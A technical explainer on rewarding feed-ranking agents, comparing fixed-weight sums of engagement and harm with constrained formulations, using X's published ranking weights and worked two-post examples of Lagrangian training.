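# Weighted-sum and constrained rewards for agents that trade engagement against harm

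## Engagement, harm signals and two ways to combine them

A recommender system is software that chooses what to show a person, such as the next post in a feed, the next video or, in a chatbot, the next reply. Firms usually tune these systems to raise some measure of use or approval, which is easy to count and tends to track revenue. But the same material can increase both engagement and harm. A post that provokes angry replies may also provoke reports, and a system tuned only to increase replies will show more posts like it. The designer must therefore decide how to combine a measure of engagement with a measure of harm. One way is to give each a fixed weight and add them into a single number. Another is to keep them separate and raise engagement while harm stays under a stated limit. The choice matters because a sum with fixed weights can push training to one end of the trade-off, where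 the system either maximizes engagement regardless of harm or avoids harm by doing nothing useful.

### A feed as a decision problem

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the *agent* learns by trial and error which choices lead to good results. Consider a feed that shows one post at a time. At each step, the agent has some information about the user, called the *state*, such as the last fifty posts and what the user did with each. The agent then picks a post, which is its *action*, and the user reacts. The rule the agent uses to pick is called a *policy*, and it may be random. For example, part of a policy might be "After two football clips, show a third with probability 0.7 and a news item with probability 0.3."

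The *reward* is the number that the agent receives after each step. The *return* is the sum of rewards over a session or longer, and designers often discount later rewards by multiplying them by a factor slightly below one for each step of delay. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. A post that gets a click now but makes the user leave ten minutes later brings a high reward but may lower the return. An agent that maximises return can in principle learn not to show such a post, which a rule based only on the next reward cannot do.

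### What the two kinds of signal measure

The *engagement term* is the part of the reward that grows with use or approval, such as watch time, replies or thumbs-up. It records behaviour, so a designer who relies on it assumes that behaviour follows interest. That assumption looks doubtful on X (formerly Twitter). *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares users' feeds with the values they professed. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), 715 users filled in a survey on 19 basic values, and the researchers scored the posts from accounts each user followed and the posts the algorithm selected. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed, and users were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with. The study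 does not measure harm, because a post can clash with a user's values without harming them, but it does give a reason to doubt that a reply means the user wants more of the same.

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, conceded part of the point in a post that appears in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026). He called the reply predictor the largest contributor to ragebait, meaning posts written to anger people into responding. He added that X had since changed the predictor's weight and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude, but the post offers no data for that drop. Facebook's angry-face reaction was similarly ambiguous, since it counted as engagement but would arguably have worked better as a sign of harm. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, which summarises leaked documents, internal research linked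 posts that drew many angry faces to toxicity and misinformation, and the company eventually cut the reaction's value to zero.

A *harm signal* is a measured stand-in for harm, such as a report, a block or a classifier's score. Harm signals from users are usually rare. If one view in 10,000 ends in a report, 100,000 views yield about ten reports, and chance alone will move that count by about three either way. If 2 percent of views end in a like, the same 100,000 views yield about 2,000 likes, with a chance error of about 2 percent. A designer comparing two policies on this much data can see a small change in likes but miss a one-third change in reports.

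They also come late. A user may put up with an author for weeks before muting, and the mute is then linked to whichever post came last. Lost sleep or a damaged friendship may never be linked to a post at all. Most of the harm leaves no trace in the logs, because people who feel worse often scroll on or close the app, and someone whom a post defames may not have an account. Conversely, some reports express only disagreement or come from an organised campaign. A classifier can score every post at once, without this delay, but it makes errors, and training against its score favours the harmful posts it misses.

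### X's ranking formula

X publishes the rule that orders its main feed, "For You", and the rule is a weighted sum. In the documentation of its May 2026 code release, X (2026) describes a model that predicts, for each viewer and each candidate post, the probability of fifteen actions. The system then computes

score = Σ (weight × P(action)).

Likes, reposts and shares have positive weights. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones.

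Twitter released a formula of the same form in 2023. Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, described the system as standard engagement prediction of the kind most large platforms use. He also noted that the formula was not in the code, because Twitter changed it too often, and that the published file had already changed once. Sources also differ on the reply weight. A post reproduced in *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, equates one reply with 27 reposts, while *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an online tool built on the 2023 formula, uses 13.5. For negative signals, PostEverywhere, a vendor that credits Twitter's documentation, gives −74 for a single category that covered "show less often", mutes and blocks, and −369 for a report.

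In 2026, X released the formula before the weights. PPC Land (2026) found no weight values in the January release, and X's May documentation gives only their signs. Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that the August release included the values. The August figures below come from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outsider's AI-assisted walk through the code, and from Social Media Today, which lists rounded values for the four negative weights. The last column is the least certain because it relies on one user's reading of a later release (Mick, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*).

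| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 | After 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 (20 between mutual followers) | 20 between mutual followers |
| "Not interested" | −74, shared with mute and block | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute author | −74, shared | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Block author | −74, shared | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |
| Report weight divided by like weight | 738 | 468 | 331 |

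The claim that "one report cancels out 468 likes" circulated widely. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* calls it a myth, which is right in the sense that the formula does not count the likes and reports a post has already received. It weights the predicted probability that the current viewer will take each action. But if the predictions are accurate, they add up over many views to the expected numbers of likes and reports, so 468 more expected likes do offset one more expected report, whether or not the designers intended that exchange rate. By late November the rate had dropped to 331 because X had raised the weight of a like and left the report weight unchanged.

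The report term cancels a post's score when 234 × P(report) = S, where S is the score from all the other predictions, so the threshold is P(report) = S/234. In its worked example, *Engagement Weight Calculator* assumes a 20 percent chance of a like and a 5 percent chance of a reply. Under the August weights those two terms give 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35, so a report probability of 0.0015, or about 1 in 670, brings the total to zero. These assumptions are generous. An ordinary post is probably closer to a 2 percent chance of a like and a 0.2 percent chance of a reply, which gives an S of 0.02 and a threshold of 1 in 11,700.

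So the ordering depends on how well the model predicts very rare events. An error of one in a thousand in the report probability shifts the score by 0.234, about as much as a change of 47 percentage points in the probability of a like. The same worked example assumes a 2 percent chance of negative feedback. If all of that feedback were "not interested", it would subtract 0.86 under the August weights, enough to push the post down the ranking even without counting reports.

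According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, comments in the code explain that the weights also allow for how common each action is, because rare actions need large weights to have any effect. A weight of −234 therefore combines a judgement of how bad a report is with a correction for its rarity. Designers can also make that correction separately by normalisation, which means rescaling each part before adding the parts together. A block carries a smaller penalty than a mute, which is hard to read as a judgement of severity alone. The reply weight is also hard to interpret. Bier described X's remedy for ragebait as a "15x boost" to replies on friends' posts, but on the same outsider's reading, the code adds 15 to a base of 5, which multiplies the weight by four.

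The formula is a ranking rule, not a reinforcement-learning agent. It scores each post for a single request and has no term for how the post will affect the viewer's later behaviour. Users' reactions do shape later feeds, but the formula does not account for this. Engineers could create an agent by using the weighted sum as a reward and training a policy to maximise its total over many sessions.

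X also applies hard constraints that no amount of predicted engagement can override. Before scoring, filters remove posts by authors whom the viewer has blocked or muted, and posts with muted keywords. After ranking, another filter removes spam, violence and gore. A post whose negative predictions outweigh the positive ones remains eligible, but the August code compresses its score into a narrow band just above zero, below every post with a better balance. Outsiders can see that the filters exist but not everything that triggers them. Kumari reported that X withheld the systems that use Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI, to predict rule violations, on the ground that publishing them would help people evade the rules.

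### The two formulations in symbols

Write E for the expected total of the engagement term under a given policy, and H for the expected total of the harm signal. A *weighted-sum reward* pays the agent, at each step, the engagement it obtained minus w times the harm signal, where w is a fixed *penalty weight*. Training then looks for the policy that will

maximise E − wH.

The *constrained formulation* takes the harm signal out of the reward and asks the agent to

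maximise E subject to H ≤ d,

where d is the *harm limit*. With several harm signals, the first version needs a weight for each and the second a limit for each.

The standard model for the second version is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, a reward, and one or more costs with a limit on the expected total of each. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, which is true of a feed only to the extent that the state includes everything that matters about the user. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy can satisfy H ≤ d and still show some users a lot of harmful material if others see little. X's filters are stricter in this respect because they act on every post.

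To set w, a designer must know how much engagement is worth giving up to avoid one more unit of the harm signal. With E in likes and H in reports, the August weights set this at 468 likes per report. Few people have a considered view on such a number, and even one that seems right in the abstract is little help in predicting how many reports the resulting policy will draw, because that depends on which posts are available and how users respond to them.

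To set d, the designer needs a limit instead, such as one report per 10,000 views. A law, a company rule or last year's figures may supply it. The designer must also know whether a policy can meet the limit and still be worth running, since even an empty feed would meet it. The designer also needs to know how the signal relates to the harm. If one harmed viewer in fifty files a report, a limit of one report per 10,000 views permits fifty harmed viewers per 10,000 views. The same undercount affects w, which would have to be fifty times larger to account for the unreported harm.

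The two formulations also respond differently when circumstances change. Suppose that a new video format doubles the replies to provocative posts. Under a fixed w, the replies may now outweigh the penalty for the reports these posts draw, so harm can rise without anyone having decided that it should. A fixed d keeps harm within the limit but doesn't reward reducing it further, so a policy at half of d scores no higher than one exactly at d with the same engagement. The Lagrangian method connects the two formulations by raising the penalty weight during training while harm exceeds the limit and lowering it while harm is below the limit.

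### Corner policies

The *trade-off curve*, or Pareto front, is the best engagement attainable at each level of harm. A *corner policy* lies at one end of the curve, where it optimizes one term at the expense of the other. At one corner, a feed shows each user whatever provokes the most replies, regardless of reports. At the other, it shows nothing, or only posts so bland that nobody reads or reports them. A weighted sum can lead to a corner policy even when w looks moderate, and this can happen in a feed with only two kinds of post.

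A one-sided policy can be the right one if the designer's values are one-sided. The designer of a video service for small children may hold that no gain in watch time justifies a frightening clip, and would choose the low-harm extreme even after seeing every alternative. A city that sends flood warnings may accept any number of mutes so long as people read the warnings. The policy is a mistake when the designer wanted a lively feed with few reports, chose a weight to express that, and got a dull feed with no reports. These cases can't be told apart from the policy alone, only by comparing its E and H with those of the attainable policies between the two extremes and asking whether the designer would have preferred one of them.

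## A feed with two kinds of post, worked by hand

Two kinds of post and one kind of viewer are enough to make a weighted sum fail. Suppose that a provocative post brings 10 units of engagement, say seconds of attention, and 1.0 units of the harm signal, say reports per thousand views. A calm post brings 6 and 0.2. These are made-up numbers. The agent fills every slot with one kind or the other, and viewers respond the same way whatever they saw before, so a policy comes down to a single number, the share p of provocative posts. Per post, the averages are

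E = 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p

H = 1.0p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.8p.

### A small change in the weight, a large change in the feed

Putting these into the weighted sum gives

E − wH = 6 − 0.2w + (4 − 0.8w)p,

which is a straight line in p with slope 4 − 0.8w. When w is below 5 the slope is positive, and the best p is 1. When w is above 5 it is negative, and the best p is 0. At exactly 5 the line is flat.

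| Penalty weight w | Score of a provocative post | Score of a calm post | Best p | Engagement | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.00 | 5.20 | 1 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 4.9 | 5.10 | 5.02 | 1 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | any | 6 to 10 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| 5.1 | 4.90 | 4.98 | 0 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 4.80 | 0 | 6 | 0.2 |

A designer who would like one provocative post in four can't get it by tuning w. Moving w from 4.9 to 5.1 replaces the whole feed, and changes that don't cross the switching point between those values have no effect. A small measurement error can also replace the whole feed. At w = 4.9, estimating the harm of provocative posts as 1.02 instead of 1.00 changes the slope from 0.08 to about −0.02, and the best feed goes from all provocative to all calm. Reports are so rare that estimating their rate to within 2 percent would be a good result.

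A harm limit has a different effect. If H may not exceed 0.4, then 0.2 + 0.8p ≤ 0.4, so p can be at most 0.25. Engagement rises with p, so the best policy uses the full limit, with p = 0.25 and engagement 7. Relaxing the limit slightly, to 0.44, raises p to 0.30 and engagement to 7.2.

That small relaxation also gives the multiplier, which is the extra engagement gained per unit of extra harm allowed. Here it is 0.2 divided by 0.04, or 5. Using 5 as the fixed weight does not single out the policy with p = 0.25, because each kind of post then scores 5, and so does every mixture of them. The multiplier is also 5 for any other limit strictly between 0.2 and 1.0, such as 0.3 or 0.9, so a reward built from it is the same whichever of these limits the designer had in mind.

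### The shape of the trade-off curve

On a plot with harm on the horizontal axis and engagement on the vertical axis, the two kinds of post are the points (0.2, 6) and (1.0, 10). Their mixtures fill the straight segment between them, which is the entire trade-off curve. Policies with equal weighted scores lie on a line of slope w. As this line slides upwards, the last point it touches on the segment is the best policy, and that point is an endpoint unless the line is parallel to the segment. A harm limit is a vertical line, which can cut the segment anywhere.

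We now add a third kind of post, mild teasing, with harm 0.5. The segment has height 7.5 at that level of harm, and the result depends on whether the new post lies above or below it.

Suppose first that teasing brings engagement 9. It beats a provocative post when 9 − 0.5w > 10 − w, which means w > 2, and a calm one when 9 − 0.5w > 6 − 0.2w, which means w < 10. For every weight between 2 and 10, the weighted sum selects an all-teasing feed, a middling policy that many designers would be happy with, so the weight no longer has to be precise. The trade-off curve now bends at (0.5, 9), with slope 10 to the left of the bend and slope 2 to the right. A harm limit of 0.4 still gives a mix of two kinds of post, two-thirds teasing and one-third calm, with engagement 8.

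If teasing brings engagement of only 7, no weight selects it, because the weight would have to be above 6 for teasing to beat a provocative post and below 3.33 for it to beat a calm one. A harm limit of 0.5 does select teasing if the policy may not randomise, because the limit rules out provocative posts and teasing beats calm by 7 to 6. If the policy may randomise, it can show 37.5 percent provocative posts and 62.5 percent calm ones, which gives the same harm of 0.5 but engagement of 7.5, so it no longer uses teasing. The weighted sum therefore correctly excludes teasing, but it still can't single out the mixture that replaces it.

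### Many viewers and many states

The geometry is the same for a realistic feed with many states. Each policy determines how often the agent is in each state and takes each action there, with later steps given less weight if the return is discounted. Total engagement is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the engagement that the action brings, and total harm is calculated the same way. The frequencies must satisfy linear balance equations, since the agent can only leave a state as often as it enters it. The possible frequencies therefore form a polytope, a flat-sided solid, whose corners correspond to the *deterministic* policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

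Grand-Clément (2026) proves in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, for discounted returns, the attainable combinations are exactly the mixtures of those that deterministic policies reach, provided that all the rewards share the same transition probabilities. Engagement and harm meet that condition when they come from the same users in the same feed. Luo and Pappas (2026) prove the matching result for long-run averages in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*. They also show that the policies at neighbouring corners choose differently in exactly one state, and that the agent can reach any point on the edge between them by randomising in that state alone.

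Suppose that provocative posts get 8 units of engagement from half the viewers and 12 from the other half, with everything else as before. The average is still 10, but a deterministic policy can now show provocative posts only to the more engaged half, which gives engagement 9 and harm 0.6. That policy is the best one for every weight on harm between 2.5 and 7.5. A harm limit of 0.4 falls between that policy and the all-calm feed, so the best policy under the limit shows only calm posts to the less engaged half and, for each post shown to the more engaged half, picks calm or provocative with equal probability. This gives engagement 7.5.

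In this example the coin's probability equals the outcome's fractional distance along the edge, because the policy doesn't affect how often each kind of viewer turns up. Luo and Pappas give a correction for cases where the policy does affect how often states come up. Suppose the designer wants an outcome a quarter of the way from policy B to policy A, and the state in which they differ comes up 20 percent of the time under A and 40 percent under B. The agent should then follow A in that state with probability 0.25 × 0.2 / (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.4), or about 0.14, rather than 0.25.

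A linear score always has an optimum at a corner, but a harm limit usually cuts an edge between corners. A binding limit therefore usually requires some randomising, in at most one state for one limit and at most n states for n limits. With thousands of different viewers, neighbouring corners lie close together, so rounding to the nearest permitted one loses little engagement. The two-post feed jumps abruptly because all its viewers offer the same exchange rate, 4 units of engagement for 0.8 of harm, and so all switch at the same weight.

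Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prove that when policies may randomise, every point on the trade-off curve is optimal for some set of positive weights. According to *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026), linear weights recover only the corners of the curve. Both are correct, because the weight that equals an edge's slope makes every point on that edge optimal, and a training run with that weight may stop at any of them. Qiu and colleagues show this with two actions that earn (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) on two rewards, the same setup as the two-post feed with different numbers. They also show that when policies must be deterministic, some points on the curve are not optimal for any weight, like the teasing post with engagement 7.

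Their preferred remedy is a nonlinear score named after the mathematician Chebyshev. It multiplies each objective's shortfall from its best possible value by a weight, and the aim is to minimise the larger result. In the two-post feed, the engagement shortfall is 4(1 − p) and the harm shortfall is 0.8p. With weights of 1 and 15 respectively, the weighted shortfalls are equal at p = 0.25, and any other share makes one of them larger, so the score has a unique optimum between the two extremes. The drawback is that the score depends on the totals and can't be broken down into the sum of per-step rewards that standard methods for solving a Markov decision process require. The designer also still has to find the weight of 15.

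### Szepesvári's argument about the reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that whatever we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. If that is right, we should be able to express any constrained problem as an unconstrained one with a suitable reward. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, argues that this is not possible in general.

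His example has two states, left and right. On the left the agent may stay or move right; on the right it can only stay. Two rewards each give 0 for staying on the left and 1 for staying on the right, but moving from left to right gives 1 under the first and −1 under the second. The agent must maximise the first reward while keeping the expected second reward at 0 or above, and for simplicity only the first step counts. If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.75, always moving earns 1 on the first reward but −0.5 on the second, which violates the constraint. Never moving earns 0.25 on both. Moving with probability 1/3 earns 0.5 on the first and 0 on the second, twice the first reward of the best permitted deterministic policy. The right probability also depends on where the agent is likely to start. If it starts on the left with probability 0.6, it should move with probability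 2/3. Unlike an ordinary Markov decision process, this constrained one has no single policy that is best from every starting point.

Szepesvári then argues that maximizing a single combined reward is not enough to solve the constrained problem, and he calls the belief that it is enough the scalarization fallacy. The combined reward adds the limit to the objective using a multiplier set to its optimal value. The constrained problem's solution is among the optimal policies for this reward, but so is at least one deterministic policy, because every ordinary Markov decision process has a deterministic optimal policy. In the example, no deterministic policy solves the constrained problem.

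He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, every strategy, including always playing rock, has expected winnings of zero. But only the even mixture is safe if the opponent can change strategy. In the two-post feed with a limit of 0.4, the multiplier λ acts as the opponent and the score is E − λ(H − 0.4). At λ = 5, every p scores 7. If λ can change, an even split scores 8 − 0.2λ, which keeps falling as λ grows. An all-calm feed scores 6 + 0.2λ, which drops to 6 when λ goes to zero. Only p = 0.25 scores 7 for every λ. This is why methods that keep adjusting λ during training can succeed where fixing it in advance at its final value cannot.

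Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, reach the same conclusion for a wider class of goals, which includes harm limits and behaving as unpredictably as possible. For some of these goals, no fixed reward on states and actions has the same set of optimal policies. Despite the paper's title, this is consistent with Szepesvári. They show that an algorithm for ordinary rewards is enough if it runs repeatedly on a reward that changes from round to round, and the solution is the average over the rounds, not the last policy.

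How much this counts against the reward hypothesis depends on what the agent's state contains. Szepesvári's result covers rewards defined on the same states and actions as the original problem. Suppose the feed's state also includes a count of the provocative posts in the current block of four slots, and the reward deducts 5 for each one after the first. The first provocative post in a block then earns 10 and each later one earns 5, while a calm post earns 6. The best policy shows exactly one provocative post in every four, with engagement 7 and harm 0.4, and needs no randomising. A single reward can therefore produce this policy, but the designer has to solve the constrained problem first to find the one-in-four figure. A defender of the hypothesis could also argue that nobody truly has a hard limit, and that 0.4 is shorthand for an exchange rate that rises steeply around that level. That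 seems plausible when the harm is annoyance, but less so when the limit is a legal duty.

Szepesvári thinks that constrained problems are different from single-reward ones, but that good methods for single rewards are still worth developing because constrained methods can use them as a component. He also grants that randomising can be hard to justify to customers and engineers, who will ask why a die decides what appears on a website. But with two limits, deciding whether any deterministic policy meets them can be as hard as finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, a problem with no known fast general method. If the policy may randomise, the same check is a linear program, which computers can usually solve quickly.

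### When the right answer scores worst

In the two-post feed, the correct mixture ties with all the others at the critical weight. In other problems, the correct solution can score worse than the alternatives. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, adapts an example with a single number x between 0 and π/2. The task is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. Here cos x can represent lost engagement and sin x harm.

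Raising x lowers the loss and raises the harm, so the best permitted x satisfies sin x = ε. For a limit of ε = 0.6, x ≈ 0.64 and the loss is 0.8. The multiplier is ε/√(1 − ε²), which is 0.75 here.

With a fixed weight c, the problem becomes to minimise cos x + c sin x. Its second derivative, −cos x − c sin x, is negative throughout the range, so the curve is concave and its minimum is at one of the ends. The value is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. Any c below 1 therefore gives x = π/2, where harm is 1 regardless of the limit. Any c above 1 gives x = 0, where there is no harm but the loss is the greatest possible. At c = 1, both ends are minima and no point between them is.

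The failure is clearer when c equals the multiplier, 0.75. The penalised objective is then 1 at one end, 0.75 at the other, and 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 1.25 at the correct answer, which is the top of the hump. The multiplier guarantees only that the slope is zero there, which is true at a maximum as well as at a minimum.

In a feed, this corresponds to increasing returns, where each further unit of harm brings more engagement than the last. The curve sags below the straight line between its ends, as it did with the poor teasing post. Randomising between the two ends would reach the points on that line. A designer who used x = π/2 for 60 percent of sessions and x = 0 for the rest would get an average harm of 0.6 and an average loss of 0.4, half the loss of the best single x with the same harm. Serving two trained models to different sessions is possible but awkward, and it would not be acceptable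 if every session had to meet the harm limit.

Ramirez and colleagues also prove the converse when the loss and the harm are both convex (bowl-shaped or flat) functions of the model's parameters. If the weight is fixed at the value of the multiplier, the constrained solution also minimizes the weighted sum, and it is the only minimum if the loss is strictly convex. These functions are rarely convex for neural networks, so practitioners have to test whether a weight works.

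Their own trials gave mixed results. In one, a linear classifier had to separate 400 points while giving one of the two classes an average probability of at least 70 percent. They tried 20 weights from 0 to 100. The 14 smallest left the average between 50 and 54 percent, and the six largest pushed it to between 75 and 99.5 percent. The jump came between weights of 1 and 2.15, and the authors concede that a finer search there might find a suitable value, so the trial shows a steep transition but doesn't show that the target is out of reach. In the other trial, they had to train a network that used about half its connections. Raising the weight from 0.001 to 1 lowered the share in use from 84.5 to 25.3 percent, with no sudden jump in the values they tried. A fixed weight worked here, though it took seven training runs to reach a share of 50.5 percent.

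A trained agent can also have a one-sided or unresponsive policy for reasons unrelated to the trade-off curve. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) measured the learning signals from separate objectives in simulated control tasks. The signals pointed in opposing directions in 36 to 53 percent of training steps, and adding them early in each update removed 60 to 65 percent of their combined size. When they kept linear weights but applied them later in each update, and also rewarded the agent for behaving differently under different weights, the agent covered more of the curve. A designer who finds a corner policy should therefore check whether a better policy exists for the same weight before blaming the weighted sum.

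### What softens the jump

The two-post feed is unusual in that the hundredth provocative post is worth as much as the first. Suppose instead that viewers tire of provocation, so that

E = 6 + 8p − 4p².

Engagement still runs from 6 to 10, but each increase in p now adds less than the one before. The slope of the weighted sum is 8 − 8p − 0.8w, which is zero at p = 1 − w/10. Each weight between 0 and 10 therefore has its own best mixture. For example, a weight of 7.5 gives p = 0.25 and engagement of 7.75. The weighted sum works here because the curve is concave, as it was with the good teasing post.

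Differences between viewers can have the same effect. Suppose nobody tires of anything, but the extra engagement from a provocative post varies evenly across viewers from 0 to 8. The best policy for a given p then shows provocative posts first to the viewers whose engagement rises most, and total engagement follows the same formula. On a large platform, viewers both tire and differ from one another, which is a reason to expect its fixed weights to behave better than the two-post feed would suggest. If provocative posts led to more provocation, as when angry replies become posts themselves, the curve would bend the other way.

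Designers can also soften the jump on purpose with a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving the policy away from a reference policy. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Take a reference that shows both kinds of post equally often, and a penalty of strength 1. The objective becomes

6 + 4p − w(0.2 + 0.8p) − [p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))].

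Setting its slope to zero gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 4 − 0.8w.

For p = 0.25 the left side is ln(1/3), about −1.10, so w is about 6.37. The KL penalty makes the objective strictly concave, so this optimum is unique and the difficulty that Szepesvári describes disappears. With the penalty in place, 6.37 is the multiplier for a limit of 0.4, and a reward that uses it as a fixed weight selects p = 0.25.

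| Penalty weight w | Best p, original feed | Best p, diminishing returns | Best p, KL penalty of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 5 | any | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Of the two remedies in the table, diminishing returns describe how viewers behave, and the mixture that follows from them is the best one for the chosen weight. The KL penalty does not change the assumptions about viewers, and it gives a mixed feed because the reference was mixed. If the reference showed 90 percent provocative posts, the weight needed for p = 0.25 would be about 9.12. At a penalty strength of 0.1, the best p falls from 0.9 to 0.1 as w goes from about 4.7 to 5.3, which is almost as abrupt as the original jump. At a strength of 10, ignoring harm would still give only 60 percent provocative posts, and reaching p = 0.25 would take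 a weight of about 18.7. Multiplying all the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing the strength by ten, so a penalty strength that softens the jump in one system may do nothing in another.

### Limits that can't be met and limits that never bind

A harm limit can also be badly set. In the two-post feed, even an all-calm policy has harm 0.2, so no policy meets a limit of 0.1. A multiplier that rises whenever harm exceeds the limit will therefore rise forever, and the growing penalty will push the feed towards the all-calm policy. Ramirez and colleagues suggest treating such growth as a warning that the constraint can't be satisfied. A single limit can be checked beforehand by training once to minimise harm alone and seeing whether the resulting harm is low enough.

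If the agent may also leave slots empty, which produces no engagement and no harm, it can meet the limit of 0.1. The best policy then shows a calm post in half the slots and leaves the rest empty, for an engagement of 3. This meets the limit, but the half-empty feed would surprise a designer who had not thought about empty slots.

At the other end, a limit of 1.0 never binds, because an all-provocative feed has harm of exactly 1.0. The best policy is p = 1, as it would be with no limit, and the multiplier is zero. A limit can also stop binding without being changed. If viewers tire of reporting and file only 40 percent as many reports, the measured harm of a provocative post falls from 1.0 to 0.4. Such posts can then fill the feed under a limit of 0.4, which previously restricted them to a quarter of it.

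## Learning the penalty weight during training: evidence from control tasks

A designer who has chosen a harm limit doesn't yet know the corresponding multiplier, so the Lagrangian method finds it during training. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from simulated robots, video-game characters and small classifiers, which researchers can train many times while counting every violation.

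### One round of the Lagrangian method

The method works on the score

L = E − λ(H − d),

where d is the harm limit and λ is the multiplier. Training changes the policy to raise L and changes λ to lower it. Each round has three steps:

1. Keep λ fixed and improve the policy, using engagement minus λ times the harm signal as the reward. Any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm will do.
2. Measure the average harm H under the new policy.
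3. Change λ to λ + η(H − d), or to zero if that number is negative. The step size η sets how fast λ reacts.

Ramirez and colleagues point out that a fixed penalty weight is the special case η = 0, because λ then stays at its starting value.

This example uses the two-post feed with a limit of 0.4, η = 2 and λ starting at zero, and assumes that step 1 always finds the best policy for the current λ. As with a fixed weight, that policy switches from all provocative to all calm at λ = 5.

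| Round | λ at the start | Best p | Harm | Harm minus limit | λ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0, 1.2, 2.4, 3.6 | 1 | 1.0 | +0.6 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 1 | 1.0 | +0.6 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 5.6 |
| 7 | 5.6 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 5.2 |
| 8 | 5.2 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 4.8 | 1 | 1.0 | +0.6 | 6.0 |

From round 5, the feed repeats a four-round cycle of one all-provocative round followed by three all-calm ones. The average over a cycle is p = 0.25, with engagement 7 and harm 0.4, which is exactly the solution to the constrained problem. But no single round produces that policy. If training stops after round 9, the designer gets a feed with 2.5 times the permitted harm. If it stops after round 8, the feed is all calm. A smaller η keeps λ closer to 5 but doesn't shrink the swings in the feed.

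### Error cancellation

The average comes out right because each round adds η times the excess to λ. After T rounds, the excesses therefore add up to at most the rise in λ divided by η. In the run above, λ never goes over 6, so the total excess never goes over 3, and the average excess is at most 0.03 after 100 rounds and 0.003 after 1,000.

That total counts slack as negative excess, so three calm rounds at −0.2 cancel one provocative round at +0.6. This is known as *error cancellation*. If we count only the violations, the feed is over the limit by an average of 0.15 per round, however long training goes on.

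The usual guarantee for the Lagrangian method applies to a mixture of all the policies from training. To get this guarantee, an operator has to save every policy and draw one at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a lot of memory and that any one policy in the draw may badly violate the limit. They write that in practice people deploy the last policy and give up the guarantee. In the two-post feed an operator could average the values of p instead, but averaging the parameters of two neural networks doesn't average their behaviour.

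Whether cancellation is acceptable depends on what the limit protects. If the limit is on a power bill, a cheap week offsets an expensive one. But someone who got the all-provocative feed gains nothing from the calm feeds that other people got later.

Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, show the same swings in a standard simulation of a walking figure. The agent had to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Within a single training run it alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground. The learning curve looked stable when averaged over several runs, so a published average can hide the swings. However, they note that when the limit is close to the lowest or highest attainable value, one of the two rewards dominates and a fixed reward gives nearly the right policy.

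### Damping the swings

In each round, training usually takes a small step towards a better policy rather than finding the best one. In the two-post feed, each round changes p by α(4 − 0.8λ) and λ by η(0.8p − 0.2), where α is the policy's step size. Both changes are zero at the solution, p = 0.25 and λ = 5, but from any other starting point p and λ circle around it. λ rises while harm is above the limit, and p starts to fall once λ passes 5. When harm gets back to the limit, λ is still above 5, so p keeps falling.

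When both updates happen simultaneously, with α = 0.1 and η = 2.5, the circle widens by about 8 percent per step until p reaches 0 or 1. The remedies below change this rate.

| Update | Long-run change in distance from the solution, per step |
|---|---|
| Plain steps | +8% |
| Optimistic steps for λ only | +2% |
| Optimistic steps for both p and λ | −11% |
| Damped λ, coefficient 5 | −8% |

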